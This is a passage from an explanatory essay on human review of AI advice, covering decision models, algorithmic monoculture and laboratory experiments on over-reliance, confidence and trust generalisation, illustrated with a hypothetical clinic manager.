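Her ratio is 12, so with the same skill in each case she greatly improves the worst adviser's answers, slightly improves the middle one's and makes the best one's worse. The best adviser gives only 10 wrong answers and 990 correct ones, so even a small rate of false objections adds far more mistakes than she removes. When she disagrees with this AI, she is wrong about nine times in ten. To break even, she could wrongly overturn no more than 6 of the 990 correct answers.

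This is why better advice makes useful review harder. Even a perfect reviewer could correct only 10 of the best adviser's 1,000 decisions. At three minutes a case, our reviewer would take 50 hours to catch six errors. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because a better AI no longer makes the obvious ones and the reviewer has fewer real mistakes to practise on. The formula leaves out both effects because it treats k and f as fixed.

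A general-purpose adviser may belong in a different row of the table for each task. A manager who reviews all its work in the same way could improve its shortlists but make its forecasts worse, and she usually doesn't know its accuracy well enough to tell whether her review is helping.

A review that lowers the number of right decisions can still be justified if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that letting through a wrong recommendation does 20 times as much harm as overturning a right one. At 99 per cent accuracy, the required ratio then falls from 99 to about 5, so our reviewer's ratio of 12 is more than enough. A clinic might accept the 20-to-1 weighting for drug doses, where an unnecessary change leads to a phone call and a missed error could injure a patient, but the same weighting would be hard to defend for the order of names on a rota.

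She could also review only the doubtful cases. Suppose the best adviser marks 50 of its 1,000 recommendations as uncertain, and 8 of its 10 errors are among them. If she reviewed just those 50, she would catch about five errors and overturn about two correct answers. That is a net gain of three correct decisions, for a small fraction of the work of reviewing all 1,000. But this depends on the AI marking the recommendations that are likely to be wrong, and it is difficult to get reliable estimates of uncertainty from language models.

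This model leaves out blame. In a clinic, a manager who overturns a correct recommendation may have to explain herself, whereas one who follows a wrong recommendation can point to the software, so she may let through errors she has noticed. If her employer instead punishes every missed error, she may overturn anything that looks slightly odd. k and f therefore depend on how her employer assigns blame as well as on her eyesight and training.

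### Who settles a decision that someone else signs

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled decisions in which the person in charge may have no opinion. A superior has the formal right to choose a project, and a subordinate can propose one. Each may or may not find out what the available projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes the one he prefers, and she approves it because choosing blindly could be disastrous and their interests partly agree. If neither finds out, they do nothing.

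Let E be the probability that the superior is informed and e the probability that the subordinate is. The subordinate settles the matter when he is informed and the superior isn't, which has a probability of (1 − E)e. If the clinic manager is the superior and her assistant is the subordinate, the assistant settles 18 per cent of the decisions when E is 0.8 and e is 0.9, and about 67 per cent when E is 0.3 and e is 0.95. The manager has the same formal authority in both cases, and the assistant is only slightly better informed in the second, so nearly all of the change comes from the manager being less likely to be informed.

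E can fall if the assistant increases the number of decisions the manager handles. Suppose she has 24 hours a week to study decisions and needs three hours for each. With ten decisions a week she can study eight, so E is 0.8. Now suppose the assistant prepares drafts so quickly that the clinic gives her 27 decisions a week. She still studies eight, so E falls to about 0.3. The assistant used to settle about two decisions a week and now settles about 18. The manager may not notice the change, because she settles as many as before.

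The arrangement may still suit her. Suppose the assistant proposes what she would have chosen 90 per cent of the time. About 24 of her 27 decisions now turn out as she would have wanted, compared with between nine and ten before. But nearly two a week now go a way she would have rejected, up from about one every five or six weeks. Whether the extra output is worth those decisions depends on which ones they are, and she doesn't find out because she didn't study them.

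The assistant could also raise E by making it quicker to study a decision. If it cut the time from three hours to an hour and a half, she could study 16 of the 27, and the assistant would settle only 39 per cent. This works if the assistant gives her the original records in a form she can check. If she reads only its summary, she doesn't know what it left out, and she probably should not count as informed.

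In Aghion and Tirole's model, E depends on how hard the superior chooses to work at becoming informed. She gains less from that work as the adviser improves. With an assistant that is informed 90 per cent of the time and agrees with her 90 per cent of the time, she gets her preferred result in 81 per cent of cases without studying anything. If the assistant is informed only half the time, she gets it in 45 per cent. So a manager with a good adviser may sensibly study less even when she has plenty of time. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who hired 181 professional recruiters to evaluate job applications. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The carelessness fits the model, but the worse decisions suggest that they reduced their effort more than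 was good for them.

The original model contains an opposite effect that does not carry over to AI. A human subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so his manager may gain by leaving him alone. An AI assistant does not become less motivated when a manager rejects its proposals, so the manager has no such reason to hold back from studying a decision herself.

The percentages also depend on several other assumptions. The model counts all decisions equally, although a sensible manager would spend her study time on the important ones. It also treats being informed as all or nothing, and her chance of being informed as independent of the assistant's. If both find the same decisions difficult, the assistant will be uninformed in many of the cases where she needs it and will settle fewer than 67 per cent.

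The assumption that she knows whether she is informed is more doubtful. A well-written draft on antibiotics could persuade her that she understands the choice when she understands only the draft. Her approval would then count in the model as her own decision, although the assistant made it. The model also omits changes over the years. If she stops studying a kind of decision, she may lose the ability to study it, and Berger and colleagues list this loss among the weaknesses of using AI as an adviser. E would then keep falling even if her workload stayed the same.

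### Many clinics with the same adviser

Clinics that each use their adviser well can still do badly as a group if they all use the same one. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this problem with a model of hiring. "Monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop.

The plainest risk is that errors repeatedly fall on the same people. Suppose five clinics each wrongly reject a good nurse 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 1 in 100,000. If all five use one AI system with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 10. The average number of wrong rejections is the same, but more good nurses are rejected by every clinic. An AI system that made half as many errors would still shut 1 in 20 good nurses out of all five.

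Kleinberg and Raghavan also found that firms that all adopt a more accurate algorithm can hire worse people than if they had all relied on their own judgement. In an invented example, two clinics each want to hire one nurse from three applicants, two good and one weak. The clinics choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining applicant on its ranking. A manager ranks the weak applicant first 20 per cent of the time, second 40 per cent and last 40 per cent. The AI never ranks her first, and ranks her second 56 per cent of the time and last 44 per cent. The order of the two good applicants is random, and separate rankings are independent. The AI's rankings are therefore more accurate than a manager's. A clinic's chance of hiring the weak applicant is as follows.

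| | Other clinic uses its own judgement | Other clinic uses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| This clinic uses its own judgement | 26% | 30% |
| This clinic uses the AI | 11% | 28% |

Each clinic does better with the AI, whatever the other clinic does. So both adopt it, and each has a 28 per cent chance of a weak hire instead of 26 per cent. This happens because the AI's first choice is excellent but its second isn't, and the clinic that chooses second from the shared ranking has to take the second. If that clinic had its own ranking, there would be a fair chance that its favourite was the good nurse the other clinic had left.

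This result requires no breakdown or change in the world, and neither clinic has made a mistake. But it depends on the kind of errors the adviser makes. Suppose that each evaluator ranked the weak applicant first 20 per cent of the time and last the rest of the time. Sharing one ranking would then be better, because when the AI was wrong, only one clinic would hire her and the other would get a good nurse. The two clinics would make a weak hire 20 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent if they judged separately. Monoculture is a reason to find out how an adviser's errors are distributed, but it doesn't follow that variety is always better.

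The hiring model also leaves out how clinics respond. They might share their results and discover that they keep rejecting the same people, or one might start looking for good nurses among the applicants the AI ranked low. But a manager may keep using the shared AI even after learning its weaknesses, because she can more easily defend a bad hire if she used the same system as everyone else than if she trusted her own ranking.

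A general-purpose adviser extends the sharing beyond one kind of decision. Clinics that use the same assistant for hiring may also use it for protocols, and a mistake it makes about a drug could then appear in all of them. Sharing an assistant can also undo a check that looks independent. If two doctors each miss one dosing error in ten, and their misses are independent, both miss one error in a hundred. But if each checks the protocol by asking the same assistant and accepting its answer, the second doctor will catch almost no errors that the first missed.

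## Laboratory experiments on following AI advice

In the laboratory, researchers know the correct answers and control the AI's advice, so they can measure how often people reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. On average, people in these experiments do better with AI advice than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. In recent experiments with chatbots, people also accepted most of the wrong answers they got when they asked for advice.

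### The usual design

In a typical experiment, a participant answers each question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The researchers score both sets of her answers and the AI's own answers. The experiment shows augmentation if her second answers score higher than her first, and complementarity if they also score higher than the AI's.

If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how much weight people give the advice. Suppose the clinic manager first predicts 430 visits a week, reads the AI's forecast of 410 and settles on 425. Her first prediction was 20 visits above the AI's forecast and she moved 5 towards it, so she gave the advice a weight of 25 per cent.

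People often adjust their estimates less than they should after receiving AI advice. In experiments described in the Journal of Management Studies' *The confidence equation*, participants stayed close to their first estimates, and those who moved further towards the AI's advice made smaller errors. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reports that 89 people who worked with seven artificial advisers also made less use of the advice overall than they could have. Some advisers were better than the participants and some worse, and some were overconfident.

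Asking for a first answer may cause some of this reluctance, since people like to defend a number they have just given. Researchers can avoid this by showing the advice with the question and comparing the results with those of a separate group that gets no advice. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* reports that the timing of the advice made no difference to performance in an experiment on detecting deepfakes, but that was a single task.

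The usual design also gives every participant advice, whether or not they want it. But the clinic manager decides when to ask her assistant, and she may ask before she has formed a view.

### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

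They put the results on a common scale using the statistic Hedges' g. To calculate it, they subtract the second group's average score from the first group's and divide by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the first group scored 2.3 points lower on average.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people using AI did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI working alone, with a g of −0.23, so the experiments did not find complementarity on average. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.39 to −0.07, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The experiments did find augmentation, because people using AI did much better on average than people working alone, with a g of 0.64. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people using AI would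 score 6.4 points more than unaided people but 2.3 points less than the better of the person and the AI alone.

Results varied widely around the average, and much of the variation depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, combining them with the AI produced better results than either achieved alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

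In one set of experiments in the review, participants from the same pool did different tasks with AI systems that were each right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better by always copying its answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either did alone.

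Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel and bird results fit this explanation. To improve on an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time, a person has to correct its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which she rejects its right ones, and only the people looking at birds did so. If this explanation is right, a manager who turns to AI mainly for subjects she doesn't know is using it where she is least able to tell good advice from bad.

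The effect also varied by type of task, with g at −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference was statistically significant, although the second figure is uncertain because it rests on only 34 results and its interval includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work benefits because it mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. The average result in those three was 0.22, but it is far too uncertain to rely on.

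The review covers a period when few people had used a general-purpose adviser, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. About 85 per cent of its results come from choices among fixed options. It also leaves out tasks that a person and an AI can do only together, because nobody can score either one alone. Its negative average is a good reason to doubt that adding a person always improves an AI's decisions, but it is weak evidence about how well a manager and a chatbot would draft a rota together.

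### What feedback changes

Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's explanations, or its confidence in its answers, made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is partly because participants had little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. The typical participant came for one session, judged about 30 cases without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions that gave people this feedback.

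Without feedback, people using AI did somewhat worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.17). With feedback, they did slightly better than that baseline (g = 0.12). Neither effect is clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues estimate an 84 per cent probability that feedback goes with better results.

The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations, g was −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, although the second figure comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This makes sense because people who never see the outcomes can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds, and can't learn what the AI's explanations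 tend to look like when it is wrong.

But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so experiments that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks in which the useful clues were easier to learn. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues checked the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, but they can't rule out unrecorded differences. In the three studies for which they had data on individual trials, participants learned to side with the better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals to learn from, but not otherwise.

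If feedback does help, it will help the clinic manager more with some tasks than with others. She learns within a week whether a forecast was close. She may wait a year to find out whether the nurse she hired was a good choice, and she never learns how the 134 applicants she didn't see would have done.

### Following a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let participants decide whether to ask an AI. Across three main experiments, people tried to solve seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

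Most participants had a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. Shaw and Nave gave it hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. They chose at random which puzzles it got wrong.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. The 238 people who had access to it got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time.

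Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the 79.8 per cent figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. People without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "followed" a wrong answer would have given the same answer anyway. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents and then read it on the screen may have counted the chatbot's answer as independent confirmation, which is correlation neglect. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm because it compares randomly assigned groups.

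The participants used some judgement, rejecting 20.2 per cent of the wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of the right ones. But because they rejected wrong answers just 2.8 times as often as right ones, overruling the chatbot helps only if it is right less than about 73 per cent of the time. With a more reliable chatbot, people who had asked for an answer would have done better to copy it every time.

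The second and third experiments tested whether a time limit or a reward changed how people responded. The table shows how often participants followed the answers they asked for.

| Experiment | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds a puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
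| Third, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The time limit made people less accurate overall. But when the chatbot was correct, people who used it at least twice got 71.3 per cent right under time pressure, compared with 51.5 per cent for people who hardly used it and had no time limit. When the chatbot was wrong, the frequent users got only 12.1 per cent right under time pressure. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

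In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others. But they still got only 45.5 per cent right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent on a puzzle they had to solve without it. The experiment can't separate the effects of money and feedback because participants got both or neither. The feedback was also of limited use because the chatbot's errors were random, so participants could learn to be wary of it but not which puzzles it would get wrong.

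Shaw and Nave made the chatbot wrong about half the time to see how people would respond, so their results don't show how much harm chatbots do in ordinary use. A rough calculation from the first experiment suggests that, if people responded the same way whatever the chatbot's reliability, access to it would improve their accuracy as long as it was right more than 36 per cent of the time. With a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would get about 67 per cent of the puzzles right, which is 21 percentage points better than working alone but 23 points worse than copying every answer.

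Most of that 23-point loss would come from puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. The same participants can therefore accept too many wrong answers and still use right ones too little. The calculation is crude, because people would probably consult a reliable chatbot more often and might check its answers less.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

If the clinic manager doesn't know which antibiotic to recommend, saying "I don't know" is useful because somebody will then ask a doctor. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to admit when they don't know.

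In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

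In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers, all of them wrong. This time, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the questions and people with it declined 3 per cent.

Participants in these two experiments lost nothing by guessing, so they had little reason to decline to answer. In the other three, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining. The fourth experiment reminded them of these rules before every question. The fifth did too, and it displayed the AI's answer automatically rather than on request.

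| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment helped only in part. In the third and fourth experiments, paid participants asked the AI for advice less often than unpaid ones, and in all three experiments they gave more right answers when AI was available. They still declined far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the experiments.

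Under the payment rules, anyone less than 50 per cent sure of an answer should have declined to give one. The fourth experiment's figures imply that, under these rules, answering so often cost people with AI about 36 cents over the six questions, while people without it lost about 3 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that. Someone who expects an AI system to be right most of the time has a good reason to give its answer instead of declining, even when money is at stake. The results may therefore show that people expected too much of this AI, not that they had stopped judging what they themselves knew.

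Without payment, people working alone answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9.2 per cent correctly. Some of those with AI must have given up a correct answer they knew or could have reached. Capraro says in IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* that this looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". People normally give much less weight to another person's advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards a human adviser's view.

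The paper had not been peer reviewed when IBM reported on it, and all five experiments used the same six questions. Because of how those questions were chosen, the results can't show how often people are misled in practice. The newer models the researchers tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. If they did, that would often be an improvement, since they would be giving the right answer instead.

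### Why confidence rises in some experiments and falls in another

Wrong advice also made people more confident. In the third film experiment, unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100, and those with AI rated theirs at 75.9. Shaw and Nave found a smaller increase, from 65.3 to 77.0. People who got wrong answers from the chatbot more often were not significantly less confident.

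An experiment with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems*, seems to have found the opposite. According to *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026), Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld had participants talk briefly with another player and decide how much money to give that player. Participants then predicted how much the other player had given in return and rated their confidence. Before making a final prediction, they saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, which the researchers had always set above or below their own. Participants were less confident after the advice, and confidence fell more among those who rejected it.

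The findings are compatible because the experiments put people in different situations. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already made a prediction when the AI contradicted it, so it makes sense that they became less sure. Participants in the film experiments could consult the AI before giving any answer, and those without it had very little confidence. The AI probably gave many participants an answer where they had none, and it makes sense that they became more sure when the answer came from a source that seemed to know.

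In experiments described in the *Journal of Management Studies*, people relied more on the AI when additional data agreed with it. When the data contradicted it, they lost confidence and went back to their intuition. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people relied more on an AI they considered accurate, particularly when they knew little about the subject. People who felt sure of their own knowledge were less inclined to use an AI, even a reliable one.

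If this explanation is right, the clinic manager should lose some confidence when the assistant disputes her staffing forecast, and gain a lot when it drafts a protocol for drugs she knows nothing about. Her risk of false confidence would be highest on tasks like the protocol, where she is least able to notice a mistake.

The evidence for this is still indirect. Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask participants for an answer before they saw the advice, so nobody knows how often the AI contradicted a view they already held. Soleimanof and Neufeld did not include a group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence may have come from asking people to think again. To settle the question, researchers could ask a random half of participants for a first answer, then show them advice that agrees, advice that disagrees or no advice.

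Losing confidence also doesn't necessarily make people's decisions worse. Among Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48 per cent of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14 per cent of those with high confidence. It was sensible for the less confident participants to take more advice, because their own judgement was less likely to be right.

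### Persuasion as a possible reason

People may follow AI advice partly because language models are good at persuading them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. In written conversations, the canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. The AI had also been more persuasive than elite competitive debaters.

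To find out how the AI got people to donate to a charity, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their conversation partner on seven ways of encouraging giving. These included stirring emotions, giving information about the issue and explaining what a donation would achieve. Because people rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven, the ratings can't show which mattered most. People who had decided to give may also have rated everything about the conversation more highly.

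Persuasive skill can't explain all of the results on advice. The AI in the first film experiment had instructions to answer briefly and didn't try to argue with anyone who doubted it, yet people still stopped saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues suggest simpler explanations, such as that people trust AI, or that committing to an answer feels easier when one is at hand. Persuasion probably matters more in a long conversation, for example if the manager questions a dose in the protocol and the assistant defends its mistake with several fluent arguments.

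## How trust formed on one task carries over to others

The clinic manager has no record of her AI assistant's accuracy on antibiotics, so when she decides how closely to read the draft protocol, she has to guess its accuracy from its work on other tasks. Experiments have found that people tend to make certain mistakes in such guesses.

### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people guess from a model's answer to one question whether it will answer another correctly.

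In an online survey, participants saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, including mathematics, law and working out which position each footballer plays after players swap.

For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change anyone's beliefs about how it would do on the other. People learn little about a model's arithmetic, for example, from its right answer about a television sitcom. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were more likely to change beliefs, and collected 18,972 examples in all. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81 per cent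 of the time, so people must generalise in fairly consistent ways.

BERT predicts that people change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent of the time) than after a right one (32 per cent). How hard the question looks seems to matter too. If a model correctly answers a simple question about colour, people don't expect it to be any better at chemistry, but if it answers incorrectly, they expect it to be worse.

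These beliefs affect how well a model performs in use, because people choose what to ask it. Vafa and colleagues write its performance as

Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)),

where t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of a person's questions that are x. An ordinary test fixes h in advance. In real use, h depends on what the person thinks the model can do.

In their example, two models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose that a user works out the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic questions, 100 in total, which it answers correctly. She decides that the second is good at mathematics in general and gives it 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. It gets 200 right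 and 100 wrong. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but its error rate on the questions she gives it is 33 per cent instead of zero. She also gets 100 more right answers, so whether she is worse off depends on how much harm the wrong ones do.

Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations matched the actual results of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 did best, scoring 0.569 out of 1, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. They also tried counting a wrong answer 99 times as much as a right one, which suits someone who uses a model only when at least 99 per cent sure it will be right. With that weighting, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392.

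In that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. GPT-4 probably did badly because its many right answers raised people's expectations on all questions, including those it got wrong. But the gap between first and last place was tiny, so it is safer to conclude that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of far weaker models. The comparison also used beliefs predicted by BERT, each based on a single answer, and someone who has used an assistant for a year has more evidence.

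### Expecting AI to struggle where people struggle

A colleague who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly add. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people reason the same way about AI, and call this "human projection".

Researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82 per cent of the problems and people solved 67 per cent. But ChatGPT's results did not correlate with difficulty for people, so it was about as likely to fail an easy problem as a hard one.

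Other participants then predicted the results and were rewarded for accuracy. For every 10-percentage-point increase in a problem's difficulty, they lowered their estimate of another person's chances by about 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by about 3.2. They seemed to realise that ChatGPT was different, but the right adjustment for ChatGPT was about zero. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem, and gained more when it solved a hard one.

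Experience didn't fully correct this. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used easy problems, of which people solved 78 per cent, and hard ones, of which people solved 23 per cent. The AI solved 66 per cent of each type, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to a human and the hard ones to the AI. The 117 participants chose between a human and the AI 60 times, on problems labelled by type, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. They then chose a policy for ten more problems of each type.

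When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34 per cent of participants gave it all 20 problems. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15 per cent did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55 to 73 per cent. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people who see the AI win on hard problems infer that it has more ability and so must win on easy ones too. The mistake made little difference here, since giving the AI all 20 problems would yield about 13 right answers instead of 14. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a similar result, that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

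Projection can also make people give up a good adviser. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey, a parenting chatbot, had given a useless answer. Some participants saw mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which one to buy. Others saw stranger mistakes, such as answering the same question with advice on brands of baby food. The stranger mistakes reduced trust by 75 per cent more than the humanlike ones did. Of the parents who saw them, 39 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent of the others.

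Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who left were probably wrong to do so. Strange mistakes may even be safer than plausible ones, because nobody would buy a car seat based on advice about baby food. If the clinic manager's assistant puts a recipe in the antibiotic protocol, the manager will notice, but she could miss a plausible wrong dose.

### Consultants and a task chosen to defeat GPT-4

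The best-known evidence that AI is better at some tasks than others comes from 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), first released as a working paper in September 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues describe an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Their "frontier" separates tasks on which AI helps people from tasks on which it makes their work worse. They call it jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

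About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, which ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster, and scored more than 30 per cent higher on quality. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a look back at the study, reports that weaker consultants improved by 31 per cent and stronger ones by 11 per cent.

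The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed complete. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those given GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also had a short training in how to use it.

GPT-4 also made wrong recommendations more convincing. Graders who didn't know the right answer marked each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI scored about 1.5 points higher out of ten than those without. A partner who judged the work by how well it read would therefore have been less likely to catch the mistake.

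Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested only one task outside the frontier, and they designed it so that GPT-4 would fail without careful guidance, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks. Each consultant worked on only one of the two projects, so success with the shoe project can't have caused anyone's failure with the brand project. Those who relied on GPT-4 too much must have already trusted it before the experiment, or wanted to save effort. The experiment shows that skilled people can fail to notice when a task in their own field is beyond the AI, but it didn't test how trust carries over from one task to another.

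### Uneven ability in newer models

All the models in these experiments are several generations old. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that any new model might succeed at tasks where earlier ones failed, so a current assistant might solve the brand case easily. ChatGPT 3.5's failures on easy mathematics are also a poor guide to what an assistant gets wrong today.

But they say the frontier is still jagged in 2026, and quote an explanation from the AI developer Andrej Karpathy. Developers now train models partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and Karpathy says this makes ability "spike" in and around subjects where such checks exist. If he is right, the assistant may improve faster at calculating a dose from a formula than at judging whether a protocol suits the clinic's patients.

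Karpathy offers an expert's explanation but doesn't measure how uneven the models are. Newer models had mixed results on Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions, which is limited direct evidence that some unevenness remains.

Better models make fewer errors, but the manager will also see a longer run of successes before the first failure, which gives her more reason to expect success on the next task.

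### When one failure counts against other systems

People can also generalize distrust too much. In *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas who lost nearly half of her care hours because of a miscalculation by either an algorithm or a person. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or person doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate. Their ratings were 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person.

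The same pattern appeared among people who worked or had trained in technology, and scores on a test of AI knowledge made no difference. Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as much more alike than humans. When the researchers told participants that the states' systems came from different contractors and had little in common, the difference between algorithms and people almost disappeared. This supports their explanation, although the message came close to telling participants what to conclude.

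This kind of distrust can discourage people from applying for services they need. Parents who had read about an algorithm's mistakes in another state were less willing to apply for family benefits than parents who had read about a person's mistakes.

These studies don't show that one failure makes people distrust AI in general. The second system always did much the same job as the first, and no comparison group rated it without reading about a failure. The studies also looked at government algorithms, not chatbots. If the clinic manager reads that another clinic's chatbot invented a dose, she may well doubt her own assistant. That would be reasonable if both products use the same underlying model, but a mistake if they had as little in common as the systems in Arkansas and Kentucky.

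### The cost of trusting every task equally

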